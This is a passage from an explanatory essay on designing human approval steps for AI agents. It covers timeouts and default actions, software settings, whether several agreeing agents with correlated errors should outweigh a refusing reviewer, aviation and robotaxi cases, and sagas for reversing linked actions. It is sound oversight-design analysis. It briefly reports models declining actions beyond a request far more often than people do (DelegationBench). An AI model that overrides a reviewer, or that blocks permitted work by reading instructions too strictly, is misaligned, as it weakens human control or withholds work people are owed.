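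| Buy time | Promise an answer tomorrow | Hold the latest payment for an hour | Pull over, if there is space |
| Smaller reversible step | Offer credit that the company can cancel | Lower the spending limit | Turn into a quieter street, if that is safe |

Refusing the refund is a sensible default, as long as the refusal isn't final and the customer can ask again. If reviewers approve 95 of every 100 such requests, paying all the unanswered ones would cost the company only about $4 per request in invalid claims. But if fraudsters learn that nobody answers at 3 am, they will send their claims then, and a smaller share of the unanswered requests will be valid.

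For the card, refusing the agent's request leaves the account open. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of fraud, a thief would take another $1,000 before anybody answers, and wrongly blocking an honest customer costs the company $50. Leaving the account open then costs $300 on average, and blocking it costs $35. At these costs, blocking is the better default whenever the chance of fraud is above about 5 per cent. A lower spending limit might be better still, since it reduces what a thief can take while letting an honest customer buy groceries.

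Stopping an automated car isn't always safe. Smith, in the piece on Waymo's blackout traffic jams, says he has pushed for four years to add a minimum requirement to the definition of a "minimal risk condition", so that stopping just anywhere would not be enough. The term comes from SAE J3016, the standard that defines levels of driving automation, and means the stable state an automated car should reach when it can't continue its trip.

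According to Smith, a car that pauses in an active lane to wait for remote help, in a way a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3, where a person has to be ready to take over. It would belong at level 4 if it kept moving safely or reached a minimal risk condition while it waited.

Stopping in the lane may still be the least bad option for a car that can't tell whether the junction is clear, since blocking traffic is usually better than hitting a pedestrian. Smith's argument implies that the car should look for a safe place to stop before it gets stuck, not that it must cross without an answer.

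Smith also points out that some stopped robotaxis blocked others. A default action that does little harm when one car takes it can therefore do much more when hundreds take it at once. If the outage had cut all wireless communications, the cars could not have received remote help, so passing the request to a second assistant would not have worked.

Passing a request on is most useful when the second reviewer's availability doesn't depend on the first's. In the example with the 12-minute timeout, suppose the agent asks two equally good reviewers from the start and accepts whichever answer comes first. The response rate doubles, the best timeout rises to 24 minutes, and the expected value increases from $25 to almost $48, before counting the cost of interrupting a second person. Two reviewers who attend the same meetings would add much less. (Scerri and colleagues leave strategies that ask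 several people at once out of their model.)

*AutoSwarm* (2026), a system for organising groups of agents, also passes on unanswered questions. After a timeout, it keeps the original question and sends it to the asking agent's superior, who can seek clarification, assign replacement work or remove an outdated dependency. A missing reply never counts as acceptance. Before starting a required wait, *AutoSwarm* checks that the intended respondent isn't waiting for the asking agent, because the two could otherwise wait for each other until the timeout.

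The default action also affects how long the system should wait, because its value replaces Q_A in the stopping rule. In the earlier example, if a reversible first step makes the default worth $30 more, the best timeout falls from 12 minutes to six and the expected value rises from $25 to about $37, even though the reviewers work no faster or better.

### Timeouts in workflow software

Software that pauses for approval comes with very different settings:

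| Software | Wait if the developer changes nothing | What happens after silence |
|---|---|---|
| El Bruno's sample | 25 seconds, in five attempts | Refuses |
| Temporal's recipe | 5 minutes | Cancels the action |
| HiveMQ's factory agents | 5 minutes | Carries out the action |
| Cloudflare's general wait function | 24 hours | Ends the run with an error |
| AWS Step Functions | Up to a year | Ends the run |

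El Bruno's *what happens when nobody approves the agent* (2026) presents a sample program in which an agent asks to buy ten shares in a simulated trade. The user gets five chances to answer, of five seconds each, and then the program refuses the request. El Bruno's principle is "Silence is not consent." The program also refuses every later request from the agent under the same prompt, so that the model can't get round the refusal by asking again. The drawback is that if the user is away for half a minute, the program also refuses any unrelated actions that come up later under that prompt. El Bruno chose such short times for a live demonstration and advises developers to set their own.

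Temporal says its software can also wait for hours, days or indefinitely without using computing resources, and that its timers survive interruptions. A long wait may therefore use almost no computing resources, but the harm from delaying the decision continues to grow.

Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* includes an example in which an expense claim waits up to seven days for approval. The sample code schedules a reminder after four hours and escalation to a manager after 24. In Scerri and colleagues' notation this is roughly H(24 hours)M(6 days), where M is the manager, followed by rejection, although the first reviewer can still answer after the escalation. If all seven days pass, the code reports that it is escalating to a manager and then stops with an error, which leaves no pending request for the manager to approve. A developer who wants a manager's answer should rely on the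 earlier escalation.

According to Cloudflare's *events and parameters*, developers can set the general wait function's timeout to between one second and 365 days. After a timeout, Cloudflare ends the run with an error unless the developer handles it.

*AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, recommends that every approval step have a timeout and an escalation path. In Step Functions, AWS's workflow service, developers set the time limit and choose what happens when it expires, such as asking a second reviewer or management, or falling back to a safe action, "typically blocking the operation".

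Cui writes in *How to handle execution timeouts in AWS Step Functions* that a run without a timeout can last a year and will look stuck to its user. SST, a toolkit for building applications on AWS, lists a default limit of 99,999,999 seconds (more than three years) for most individual tasks, so in practice those tasks have no limit by default.

Developers can also create a timeout by accident. AWS warns that if an agent in its AgentCore service waits for a reviewer in a way that blocks the service's regular health checks, the session ends after 15 minutes. A company that intends to give its reviewers a day might therefore lose every request they don't answer within 15 minutes.

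HiveMQ makes software that connects factory machines. Its agents take the unusual approach of treating an action as approved by default if nobody answers within five minutes, according to HiveMQ's *Set Human Oversight*. Customers can change this setting, and HiveMQ recommends "reject" for high-impact actions, such as deleting records.

That recommendation can be wrong for emergencies. In one of HiveMQ's own examples, an agent asks to stop a production line because a measurement has failed quality checks. If nobody answers within ten minutes, the system rejects the request and the line keeps running. That may be right if a false alarm is likely and stopping is expensive, but the line could go on making faulty parts all night. The system could instead set those parts aside for inspection, which is a smaller step and easy to reverse.

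HiveMQ also advises customers to match the timeout to how often the agent runs, because requests from several cycles can otherwise pile up. For unstaffed hours, it suggests notifying someone on call or running the agent only when staff are present. It also suggests a short timeout, with the agent going ahead when it expires, but only for actions that are acceptable without approval.

With a fixed timeout, the share of actions that people decide also depends on how busy the reviewers are. The reviewer in the queueing example needs two minutes per request on average. With a five-minute timeout, and if expired requests stay in the queue, about 29 per cent of requests time out when 15 arrive an hour, and about 78 per cent when 27 do. On a busy day, agents therefore get much less done if the default is to refuse, and take most of their actions without anybody's approval if the default is to proceed.

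## When the reviewer disagrees with several agents that agree

Suppose the booking company has three agents check the 4,000 rows before it deletes anything. All three conclude that the rows are duplicates. The reviewer reads the request, thinks the rows belong to separate customers, and refuses.

The company has to work out whether the reviewer or the agents are more likely to be right about the rows. It also has to decide who has the authority to make the decision, and a better track record doesn't settle that. An accountant can be sure that an invoice is valid and still lack the authority to pay it.

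### What three votes are worth

Assume that before anybody looks, the rows are as likely to be duplicates as not. Each agent gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time and the reviewer 90 per cent, whichever answer is true. An agent is then four times as likely to report duplicates when the rows are duplicates as when they aren't. If all the errors are independent, the agents' votes multiply to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, while the reviewer's answer counts nine to one the other way:

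odds that the agents are right = 4³ : 9 = 64 : 9

The agents are therefore right with a probability of 88 per cent if their errors are independent. If they always err together, for instance because all three read a "duplicate" flag that one faulty script has set, the second and third votes add nothing. The odds that the agents are right are then 4 : 9, a probability of 31 per cent.

With n independent agents, the odds in the agents' favor are 4ⁿ to 9, which are even when n is about 1.6. Three agents therefore outweigh this reviewer only if their agreement counts as much as that of more than about 1.6 independent agents.

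The 88 per cent also depends on the starting odds. It falls to 70 per cent if only one in four sets of suspicious rows turns out to be duplicates.

A single accuracy figure also hides the fact that a reviewer's approvals and refusals can differ in strength as evidence. Suppose a tired reviewer refuses only 30 per cent of bad requests and 1 per cent of good ones. An approval is then weak evidence, because a good request is only 1.4 times as likely to be approved as a bad one. A bad request is 30 times as likely to be refused as a good one, so a refusal is much stronger evidence than nine to one. People who click by reflex click "approve", so a refusal suggests that the reviewer noticed something.

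### How far models' errors coincide

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of several hundred language models. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Picking wrong answers at random would have given 33 per cent. This agreement was higher between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies.

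These percentages can't go straight into the calculation above. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong agents always give the same answer, so what matters is how often they are wrong about the same cases. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured that with nine models from seven model families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A formula from survey statistics converts that into a number of independent votes:

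effective votes = number of agents / (1 + (number of agents − 1) × average correlation)

The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas Kohli calculates that nine independent voters of similar accuracy would be right 99.99 per cent of the time. On two similar tasks, the panel was equivalent to between 2.3 and 2.5 independent votes, and the best single model outperformed the whole panel on both.

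By the same formula, three agents with a correlation of 0.39 are worth about 1.7 votes, barely above the balance point of 1.6. If they disagree with a reviewer who is right 90 per cent of the time, the probability that they are right is about 53 per cent. This conversion is rough, because different patterns of error can produce the same average correlation. If the three agents share a single answer 39 per cent of the time and otherwise err independently, the probability is 46 per cent. In both cases, the three agents are about as likely to be right as the one reviewer.

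*SynthAVE* (2026), a project that uses language models to label e-commerce data, found a similar overlap among 21 judges. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. At those rates, three agents from the same family are equivalent to roughly 1.5 independent votes, and three from different families to 1.8, so the choice of models alone could decide a close case. Unlike Kohli's panel, this one outperformed each of its members, but its 21 judges were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes.

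*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) proves that if judges' errors are equally and positively correlated, there is a limit to how much independent evidence they can provide. With a correlation of 0.39, that limit is about 2.6 independent votes, however many agents the company uses as judges.

Some pairs of models give the same wrong answers much less often than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) took repeated answers to hard science questions and paired each answer from one model with each answer from another to the same question. Among pairings with at least one wrong answer, the share in which both models gave the same wrong answer ranged from 46.5 per cent to 2.1 per cent across four example pairs of models. A company could test its own agents this way before treating their agreement as evidence.

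The agents' confidence may not reveal a shared error. In a small exploratory comparison of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and several of Anthropic's Claude models, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that models from both companies were highly confident in the wrong answers they shared. All four models got six of the 46 questions wrong.

Much of this evidence comes from models that newer ones have surpassed, and the calculation depends heavily on accuracy. A single agent that is right 95 per cent of the time has odds of 19 to 1. If it disagreed with the reviewer, it would have a 68 per cent chance of being the one that is right, and it would no longer matter much whether two more agents made the same errors. The company therefore needs accuracy figures for both the reviewer and the agents on the kind of decision in dispute.

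### Whether a refusal should always stand

Suppose the company does measure everyone's accuracy, and the agents come out ahead. There is still an argument that the reviewer's refusal should stand:

1. The reviewer answers for the outcome, so the reviewer should be able to prevent it.
2. The reviewer knows what the company wants, which the agents may not.
3. A refusal leaves things as they are, so a mistaken refusal does limited harm.
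4. A refusal should therefore stand, however many agents disagree with it.

The first premise supports giving somebody a veto, but not necessarily this reviewer. The company could instead give the final say to a database engineer and hold the engineer responsible. Responsibility does count against deciding by majority, because if agents could outvote the reviewer, whoever chose how many copies of an agent to run would control the decision.

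Whether the second premise holds depends on what the dispute is about. *The Future of Disaster Response* (Schurr, Marecki and colleagues) distinguishes decisions that people must be allowed to make for moral or political reasons from those they make better because they have wider knowledge. If the reviewer refuses because a court case requires the company to preserve the rows, the agents' agreement that they are duplicates is irrelevant. But if the reviewer refuses because two customers look like different people, the dispute is factual, and the agents may have better evidence.

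The third premise holds for the deletion. Suppose that deleting genuine customers would cost the company $10,000 and keeping duplicates for another day would cost $200. Deleting now is worthwhile only if the probability that the rows are duplicates exceeds 98 per cent. If three independent agents disagree with the reviewer, that probability is only 88 per cent, so the refusal should stand even though the agents are probably right. It would take five independent agents to pass 98 per cent. If the agents' errors have a correlation of 0.39, the same rough conversion as before gives a limit of about 80 per cent, no matter how many agents agree.

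When wrongly accepting and wrongly refusing do different amounts of harm, the best number of votes to require depends on how harmful each error is, and correlated errors can also change that number. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) supports this with votes from 28 language models on four tasks.

But a refusal can also be the more harmful choice, as with the request to block a bank card after suspected fraud. The argument therefore justifies letting a refusal stand only when leaving things as they are is safe.

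### When the reviewer orders an action

Suppose the reviewer tells an agent to delete the rows, and three other agents report that the rows are *not* duplicates. If the reviewer's answer always wins, the company deletes the rows on one person's word against three checks. None of the premises about refusals covers this case well, partly because the instruction changes data, so a mistake may be impossible to undo.

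One way to treat both cases consistently is to let either side stop the action but require both to agree before it starts. The rows then stay in place whether the reviewer or the agents object, and the company loses some time. This only works if the system can wait safely, which is not possible for two aircraft on a collision course.

On 1 July 2002 a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that alerts pilots to nearby aircraft and, if a collision threatens, issues instructions to climb or descend. The two aircraft's systems coordinate so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

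According to BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German account, the air traffic controller in Zurich noticed the conflict too late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. The Tupolev's crew then received a TCAS instruction to climb, while the Boeing's crew received one to descend and began to do so within about two seconds. The Tupolev's crew noticed the contradiction but kept descending, as the controller had told them to. Learmount, who covered the findings for FlightGlobal, thinks the controller may have confirmed their decision by repeating the instruction seven seconds later. The Tupolev's crew also ignored a later TCAS instruction to increase their climb.

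The Boeing's crew received the TCAS instruction to descend only 36 seconds before the collision. They told Zurich they were descending 13 seconds before the collision, so when the controller gave his order, he could not have known what TCAS would instruct them to do.

The controller differed from a reviewer in an approval step, because TCAS didn't need his permission. But the pilots faced the same choice between a person's order and two systems that agreed. The systems agreed because they had coordinated, so their agreement was more a joint plan than two separate pieces of evidence. The reason to follow them was that the plan worked only if both crews followed it, not that they outnumbered the controller. If one crew obeyed TCAS and the other obeyed the controller, both aircraft could descend, as they did.

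The crews therefore needed to know in advance which instruction took priority. BFU counted the rules among the causes, calling them incomplete and partly contradictory. Albright, in *case study dhl 611 & bashkirskie avialinii 2937*, a pilot's review of the accident, writes that US rules already directed pilots to follow TCAS, while those of ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, did not address the question. He also describes a near-collision over Japan 17 months earlier between two aircraft with 677 people on board, in which a controller's instruction contradicted TCAS.

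The BFU concluded that the only allowable procedure is for the crew to follow the TCAS instruction at once and tell the controller that they are doing so. It rejected checking with the controller first because that could use up the time needed to avoid the other aircraft. Under ICAO's later rules, pilots must likewise follow TCAS even if it contradicts a controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

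This rule gives the machines priority for one kind of manoeuvre, in an emergency that lasts less than a minute. It doesn't follow that an office agent should override a reviewer. The deletion can wait, and no other agent is doing something that becomes dangerous if the reviewer refuses.

### The school bus in Austin

A refusal can also be hard to recognise. On 12 January 2026 at about 7:55 am, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

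These details come from the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the US, has not yet determined a cause. There was no crash. A month earlier, Waymo had announced a recall to update the software of 3,067 cars after several reports of its vehicles passing stopped school buses.

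The assistant's "no" allowed the car to drive. A system that always obeyed refusals but questioned approvals would have to classify each answer by what the car does in response, not by the word the assistant uses.

Senator Edward J. Markey's office cites the case as evidence against the companies' assurance that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. It also asks whether the assistant had a US driver's licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated pictures. Neither explanation seems likely, because the NTSB says the assistant was in Michigan, and the Waymo assistants who lack US licences and have the longest delays work overseas. A delay of a fraction of a second also wouldn't explain the assistant's answer if the stop arms were out the whole time.

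Only one agent took part in this dispute, but the same calculation applies. Suppose the car was 80 per cent sure that the signals were active, and assistants are right 90 per cent of the time. After the assistant's "no", the probability that the signals are active is still 31 per cent. Suppose also that wrongly driving past is 100 times as bad as waiting unnecessarily. The car should then go only if the probability is below about 1 per cent. For a single answer to bring it that low, the assistant would have to be right about 99.7 per cent of the time. On these invented figures, the car should have asked again or waited for the bus to leave, even though the assistant was more likely to be right than the car.

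The other drivers were also poor evidence that it was legal to pass the bus. Four had already passed it when the assistant replied, and one more followed the Waymo car past it, but drivers who follow the car in front aren't judging the bus independently.

### When human orders make a team worse

Schurr and colleagues ran disaster-response experiments to test what happens when a person directs a team of agents. Their system, DEFACTO, controlled simulated fire engines in a burning city. In one arrangement the agents alone assigned engines to fires, and in another a person did. In two mixed arrangements the agents tried first and left the rest to the person. The agents acted individually in one of these and as a team in the other. The researchers scored each arrangement by the number of buildings saved.

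Three volunteers each completed 27 runs of 15 minutes, with four, six or ten engines. With four engines, the arrangements that involved a person did better than the agents alone. With ten, the agents alone beat every other arrangement for two of the three volunteers. For two volunteers, the mixed arrangements saved fewer buildings with six engines than with four, although the agents alone kept improving as the team grew.

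Schurr and colleagues attribute the overall pattern to a limit on how many agents one person can direct effectively. A person may make better decisions about each fire and still leave most of the engines badly placed. The researchers hadn't found out why results dropped at six engines. The experiment had only three volunteers, so it can't show how common the effect is, but it does show that human orders can do more harm as the team grows.

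The amount of work left to the person may matter as much as who has the final say. Ramchurn, Wu and colleagues (2016) ran a disaster-response game in which human commanders could request plans from a planning agent. These commanders took a more supervisory role and completed more tasks, more efficiently, than people who coordinated without the agent. Ramchurn and colleagues also warn that this flexibility could lead to poor performance if left unchecked.

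In *RIAACT*, Schurr, Marecki and Tambe (2008) noted that people and agents may see a situation very differently and so make inconsistent decisions, while the team has a deadline and can't predict how long a person will take. In their approach, which they developed further in 2009, the team plans for resolving an inconsistency just as it plans for fighting a fire. Resolving it takes an uncertain amount of time, and the team can stop before it is finished.

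This avoids a fixed rule that either the person or the agents always win. As with any timeout, the team weighs the benefit of a better decision against the harm from delay. Checking is therefore usually most useful when the odds are near even. If the agents have a 53 per cent chance of being right, either side would be wrong about half the time, so an hour spent comparing booking records could prevent a serious mistake. Near Überlingen, the likely harm from a mistake was far greater, but there was no time left to check.

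### How agreement can sway the reviewer

A dispute may also end because the reviewer gives in. That is reasonable if the agents pointed out a fact the reviewer had missed, but less so if the reviewer just felt outnumbered.

Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) summarise several relevant experiments in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*. In one, people with a panel of AI advisers conformed less when a single adviser dissented, while wider disagreement confused them. In another, both individuals and small groups often treated correlated signals as if they were independent. A reviewer who does that may treat three agreeing agents as 64-to-1 evidence when shared errors have reduced it to about 10 to 1, or 4 to 1 if the agents all copied the same flag.

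Older research that Sasahara and colleagues cite found that the influence of a minority view depends partly on how many sources share it. Three agreeing agents would probably also sway a reviewer more than one would. How much more is an open question, particularly for a reviewer who has the authority to refuse. Sasahara and colleagues present a mathematical model and leave testing people's reactions to future experiments.

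Their model shows how much disagreement to expect from good advisers. If 20 independent advisers are each right 90 per cent of the time, each side will have at least two advisers in about 61 per cent of cases, even though the majority is almost certain to be right. All 20 will agree about 12 per cent of the time. If a company's 20 agents agree on nearly everything, the questions may be easy, or the agents may be making the same errors.

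### Handling the dispute

If there is time, the system should first hold the action. For the deletion this means leaving the rows alone, whoever objects, and for the car it means staying behind the bus. Where holding is itself dangerous, as with aircraft in flight, the company has to decide in advance whose instruction takes priority and tell everyone involved.

The system should then show the reviewer each agent's evidence separately. "Three agents recommend deletion" gives the reviewer a reason to yield but nothing to check. It is more useful to know that the first agent compared names, the second compared addresses and the third found that both sets of rows used the same payment card. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) argues for examining the agents' reasoning instead of only counting their answers, because correlated agents can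 behave like an echo chamber. To guard against automation bias, the reviewer should again record a view before seeing how the agents voted.

Next, somebody should check whether the agents' judgements share a source. The agents may have used the same model or read the same table, or one may have seen another's conclusion. If all three relied on the script's "duplicate" flag, their agreement counts as one judgement, and the company should get another based on different evidence, such as the payment records. In the *SynthAVE* experiment, adding a judge from a different model family helped more than adding the same model with a new prompt. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that even a different company's model won't be fully independent.

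A second reviewer can help if time allows, especially one who sees the evidence but not the first reviewer's answer. A second reviewer who only reads the first one's notes may repeat the same mistake, as an agent would. Two independent reviewers who are each right 90 per cent of the time outweigh three independent agents, by odds of 81 to 64. If the reviewers contradict each other, the company also has to settle a dispute between people.

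Finally, the reviewer should record a reason, even if it is only one sentence. If the reason is "These are father and son", the agents can check it against dates of birth. If it is "We need these rows for a court case", it concerns the company's aims, and the agents can't overrule it, however many of them agree. Over time, the company can also use these records to see how often the reviewer and the agents were right when they disagreed. This is a better guide to the next dispute than their accuracy on all requests, because most requests are easy.

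## Contradictory decisions on linked agents

Contradictory decisions can be hard to notice when several agents request approval for separate parts of one plan, because each decision can look right on its own. The disagreement is more obvious when a reviewer refuses a deletion that three agents recommend.

Suppose a shop buys kettles for $30 each and sells 400 a month at $50. A pricing agent proposes a 20 per cent cut, to $40. A stock agent expects the cut to raise sales and asks to order 1,000 kettles instead of the usual 400. An advertising agent asks to spend $1,000 on a campaign announcing the new price. At 10:00 a reviewer approves the order because it matches the sales forecast. At 10:20 a reviewer refuses the cut because it would halve the profit on each kettle. Both decisions are reasonable, but the shop will now receive 600 more kettles than it can expect to sell this month.

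| What the shop carries out | Profit on the month's sales | What else happens |
|---|---|---|
| The whole plan | $9,000 | – |
| None of it | $8,000 | – |
| The larger order only | $8,000 | 600 unsold kettles, which cost $18,000 |
| The cut and the campaign only | $3,000 | Up to 600 customers find the kettle sold out |

If reviewers judge the three requests independently and approve each with a probability of 90 per cent, they approve all three 72.9 per cent of the time and refuse all three 0.1 per cent of the time. In the remaining 27 per cent, they approve some and refuse others. With ten linked requests, the decisions would be mixed 65 per cent of the time.

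Not every mixed outcome is harmful. In 8 of those 27 percentage points, the reviewers refuse only the campaign, and the shop may just sell fewer kettles than it hoped. In the other 19, either the cut goes ahead without the stock, or the order or campaign goes ahead without the cut. The decisions may also not be independent. A reviewer who likes the whole idea tends to approve every part, which makes mixed outcomes rarer. A reviewer with a fixed budget may approve the order and then refuse the campaign because the money has been spent, which makes mixed outcomes more common.

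### Where the contradictions come from

The simplest cause of contradictory decisions is that one reviewer sees linked requests separately. If an order request lists forecast sales of 1,000 but doesn't mention that the forecast depends on a price cut to $40, even an attentive reviewer can't tell that refusing the cut later will undermine the order.

A reviewer can also change their mind. If the supplier announced a price rise at 10:15, the cut no longer makes sense, so the refusal is correct and the system should reopen the approval of the order. Or the reviewer may be inconsistent, and would have judged the same request differently twenty minutes earlier. A company can test for this by sending a reviewer an old request again. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) repeated five questions to measure how consistent its human raters were with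 themselves.

Different reviewers may apply different standards. A purchasing manager asks whether the goods will sell, while a finance manager asks how much each sale earns. Neither has made a mistake, so asking them to be more careful wouldn't remove the contradiction.

A reviewer's decision can conflict with a standing instruction. Suppose a shop's owner told the agents last month never to discount by more than 15 per cent, and a reviewer now approves a 20 per cent discount. The reviewer may be making an exception or may not know the rule. If the system always follows the newest decision, a reviewer can cancel a rule without knowing it exists, but nobody can make an exception if the system always follows the rule. The system should show the reviewer the rule, ask whether the approval is meant as an exception, and check that this reviewer is allowed to grant one.

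Agents may also read such instructions more strictly than people do. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) gave ten language models and three people the same proposed actions, some of which went beyond the user's request. In one case, the user had asked only for a review of their calendar, and the agent proposed moving a meeting. When the action went beyond the request, the models' rate of going ahead fell by 78 to 100 percentage points, while the share of people's votes for going ahead fell only from 81 to 53 per cent.

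### Recording what depends on what

The system can catch the contradiction at 10:20 only if it has a record that the order depends on the price cut. The stock agent could include this in its request by writing "1,000 kettles, assuming a price of $40 from Monday."

Luo and Leon-Garcia represent an application as a graph of agents, tools, data sources and checkpoints, with links between those that interact. This graph is a useful start. It shows that the stock agent gets information from the pricing agent, but not that this order relies on this price cut. The company would have to record that dependency for each request.

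With such a record, the system can request approval for the cut first and send the other requests only if the cut is approved. This lowers the chance of a mixed outcome from 27 to 17 per cent, but it takes longer. If each answer takes 20 minutes on average, three in a row take an hour. If the system sends all three requests at once and the waits are independent, the last answer arrives after about 37 minutes on average.

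If two decisions depend on each other, somebody has to make them together, because asking for approval in sequence doesn't work. The stock order makes sense only if the shop cuts the price, but without the order, the price cut would make the shop sell out at half its usual profit.

### Reviewing the plan as one request

The system can combine the three actions into one request. The reviewer then compares $9,000 with $8,000 and gives a single answer, so the shop can't end up with only part of the plan approved.

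The request can't go out until the slowest agent has finished its part. It also needs a reviewer who understands pricing, purchasing and advertising, or several reviewers who confer. A reviewer may reject a good plan because of one weak part, or approve the weak part because the rest looks sound. If the reviewer would accept a 10 per cent cut, the stock agent has to recalculate the order, and the new plan needs another approval because nobody has seen the new figures.

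Large groups make these problems worse, so the company should group only actions whose value changes when a reviewer refuses one of the others. A request to restock teapots doesn't belong in the kettle plan, even if it goes to the same supplier.

### Holding every action until all are approved

If different people have to approve linked actions, the system can hold all the actions until the last approval arrives. Databases have a standard procedure for this, called two-phase commit. In the first phase, a coordinating program sends each database a request to prepare its change, and each database replies whether it is ready. In the second phase, if every database is ready, the coordinator sends them all a command to make the change. Otherwise, it sends a command to drop it.

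For the kettles, the supplier would reserve 1,000 units and the advertising platform would hold a slot, while the price stayed at $50. The refusal at 10:20 would release both reservations before any customer had seen a change.

Traditional transactions of this kind have the drawback of locking resources across several databases, according to Conduktor's *Saga Pattern for Distributed Transactions*, a software company's explanation of the main alternative. Other work that touches the same data then can't proceed, as Reactive Design Patterns' *Saga* points out. Such a lock may last a fraction of a second between programs, but with people in the process, the supplier would be unable to sell those 1,000 kettles for an average of 37 minutes, and in 27 per cent of cases would have reserved them for nothing. The first approval would also be half an hour old, on average, when the last one arrived,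 so it might be stale.

Many suppliers won't reserve goods for free, and some services don't take reservations at all, but the company can still hold the actions on its own side. *Janus* (2026) describes a system called Cordon, which puts an agent's outside actions in an outbox and releases them only after checking the whole task. This ties up no stock at the supplier, but the kettles may have sold out by the time the order is sent.

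### Acting first and reversing later

*Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) addresses database jobs that hold locks for so long that they significantly delay shorter jobs. It proposes splitting a long job into a sequence of small transactions, called a saga, so that other work can run in between. The database system guarantees that either every transaction in the saga finishes or compensating transactions run to amend what has already happened.

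In a saga, the order goes out as soon as a reviewer approves it at 10:00. When the reviewer refuses the cut, the system cancels the order. Each step needs its own compensation, and most leave something behind:

| Step | Compensation | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Order 1,000 kettles | Cancel the order or return the goods | A cancellation fee |
| Book the campaign | Cancel the booking | People who have already seen the advertisement |
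| Cut the price to $40 | Restore it to $50 | Sales at $40 and competitors' reactions |

*A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* describes compensations that range from a traditional undo to a special-purpose repair. For example, a shop might send an apology and a voucher to customers who saw the wrong price. Bhatia and Neuman (2026) point out in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* that no protocol can undo a market price to which competitors have already reacted. The price cut should therefore come last in the saga, after the steps that the shop can reverse.

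Whether to hold or reverse depends on what each costs. Suppose cancelling the order costs 15 per cent of its value, or $4,500. There is a 17 per cent chance that a reviewer approves the order and refuses something else, so the expected fee is about $770. The whole plan earns $1,000 more than doing nothing, but gets full approval only 73 per cent of the time, so its expected gain is about $730. The saga therefore loses about $40 on average, even before any fee for the campaign. Starting a month-long promotion 37 minutes late loses the shop almost nothing, so it should hold the order. If cancellation were free and the supplier's offer expired at 10:05, the saga would be better.

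A saga also depends on compensating actions that work. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises an earlier system, SagaLLM, for using a language model to find the inputs for these actions, since the model may get them wrong. For example, a model that picks the wrong order number would cancel somebody else's goods. It is safer if a developer writes the cancellation in advance and the system saves the order number when it places the order.

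Few agent systems seem able to undo an agent's actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of the 435 works it examined offer any way to roll them back.

### Telling the other agents about a refusal

The refusal at 10:20 goes to the pricing agent, because that agent sent the request. By then the stock agent has placed its order, the advertising agent's request is waiting for a reviewer, and a warehouse agent has started clearing shelves for the delivery. These three agents will carry on unless the system notifies them of the refusal.

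The system should follow the recorded dependencies from the cut to every action that relies on it, including indirect ones such as clearing the shelves. What it does next depends on how far each action has got:

- It withdraws requests that are still waiting, so that nobody approves the campaign at 10:30.
- It cancels approvals that agents haven't used yet.
- It stops running actions at a safe point.
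- It compensates for finished actions, or passes them to a person if it can't.

*Mnemosyne* (2026), a design for checking and repairing AI-generated workflows, reverses linked actions as a group, starting with those that depend on others. The shop would cancel the campaign before the order, so that it never advertises kettles that aren't coming. The design also puts repairs through the same checks as any other action, which is sensible when a cancellation costs $4,500 but may mean another wait for a reviewer.

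Reversing one agent's work can also disturb another's. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that if several agents act at the same time, undoing one agent's actions may require coordination with the rest. For example, the warehouse agent may already have moved teapots to make room, and another agent may have promised their old shelf to a different product.

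The news is hardest to deliver across company boundaries. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* observes that an organisation can reach the whole system only when it governs every agent in it. If the shop has given a supplier's agent a digital token that authorises an order, the supplier can often verify the token without contacting the shop. Bhatia and Neuman explain that this makes such tokens convenient but hard to revoke immediately. The shop can make the token expire quickly, or require the supplier's agent to check with the shop before shipping, which makes the token less convenient.

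Bhatia and Neuman propose putting the compensation inside the token. The supplier's agent was never part of the shop's plan, so it may have no other way to learn how to cancel. The proposal is untested, and they leave open which company would be legally responsible for carrying out the compensation.

Bhatia and Neuman also object to treating a safe stop as a success when it leaves somebody with a loss. In their example, a user's agent pays a deposit to reserve a flat, and then the letting agency's agent demands excessive personal data. A security monitor stops the process and the user loses the deposit. They argue that the system should first show the user what it has completed, what is pending and what it can't reverse, and let the user choose which loss to accept.

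At the shop, the reviewer should therefore see at 10:20 that refusing the cut means paying $4,500 to cancel an order. The reviewer needs this information, but it also adds pressure to approve a cut they would have refused at 10:00. Refusing becomes more expensive when an agent acts early on the assumption of approval, which is a reason to hold costly dependent actions until a reviewer has decided on the action they rely on.

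### How often reviewers agree

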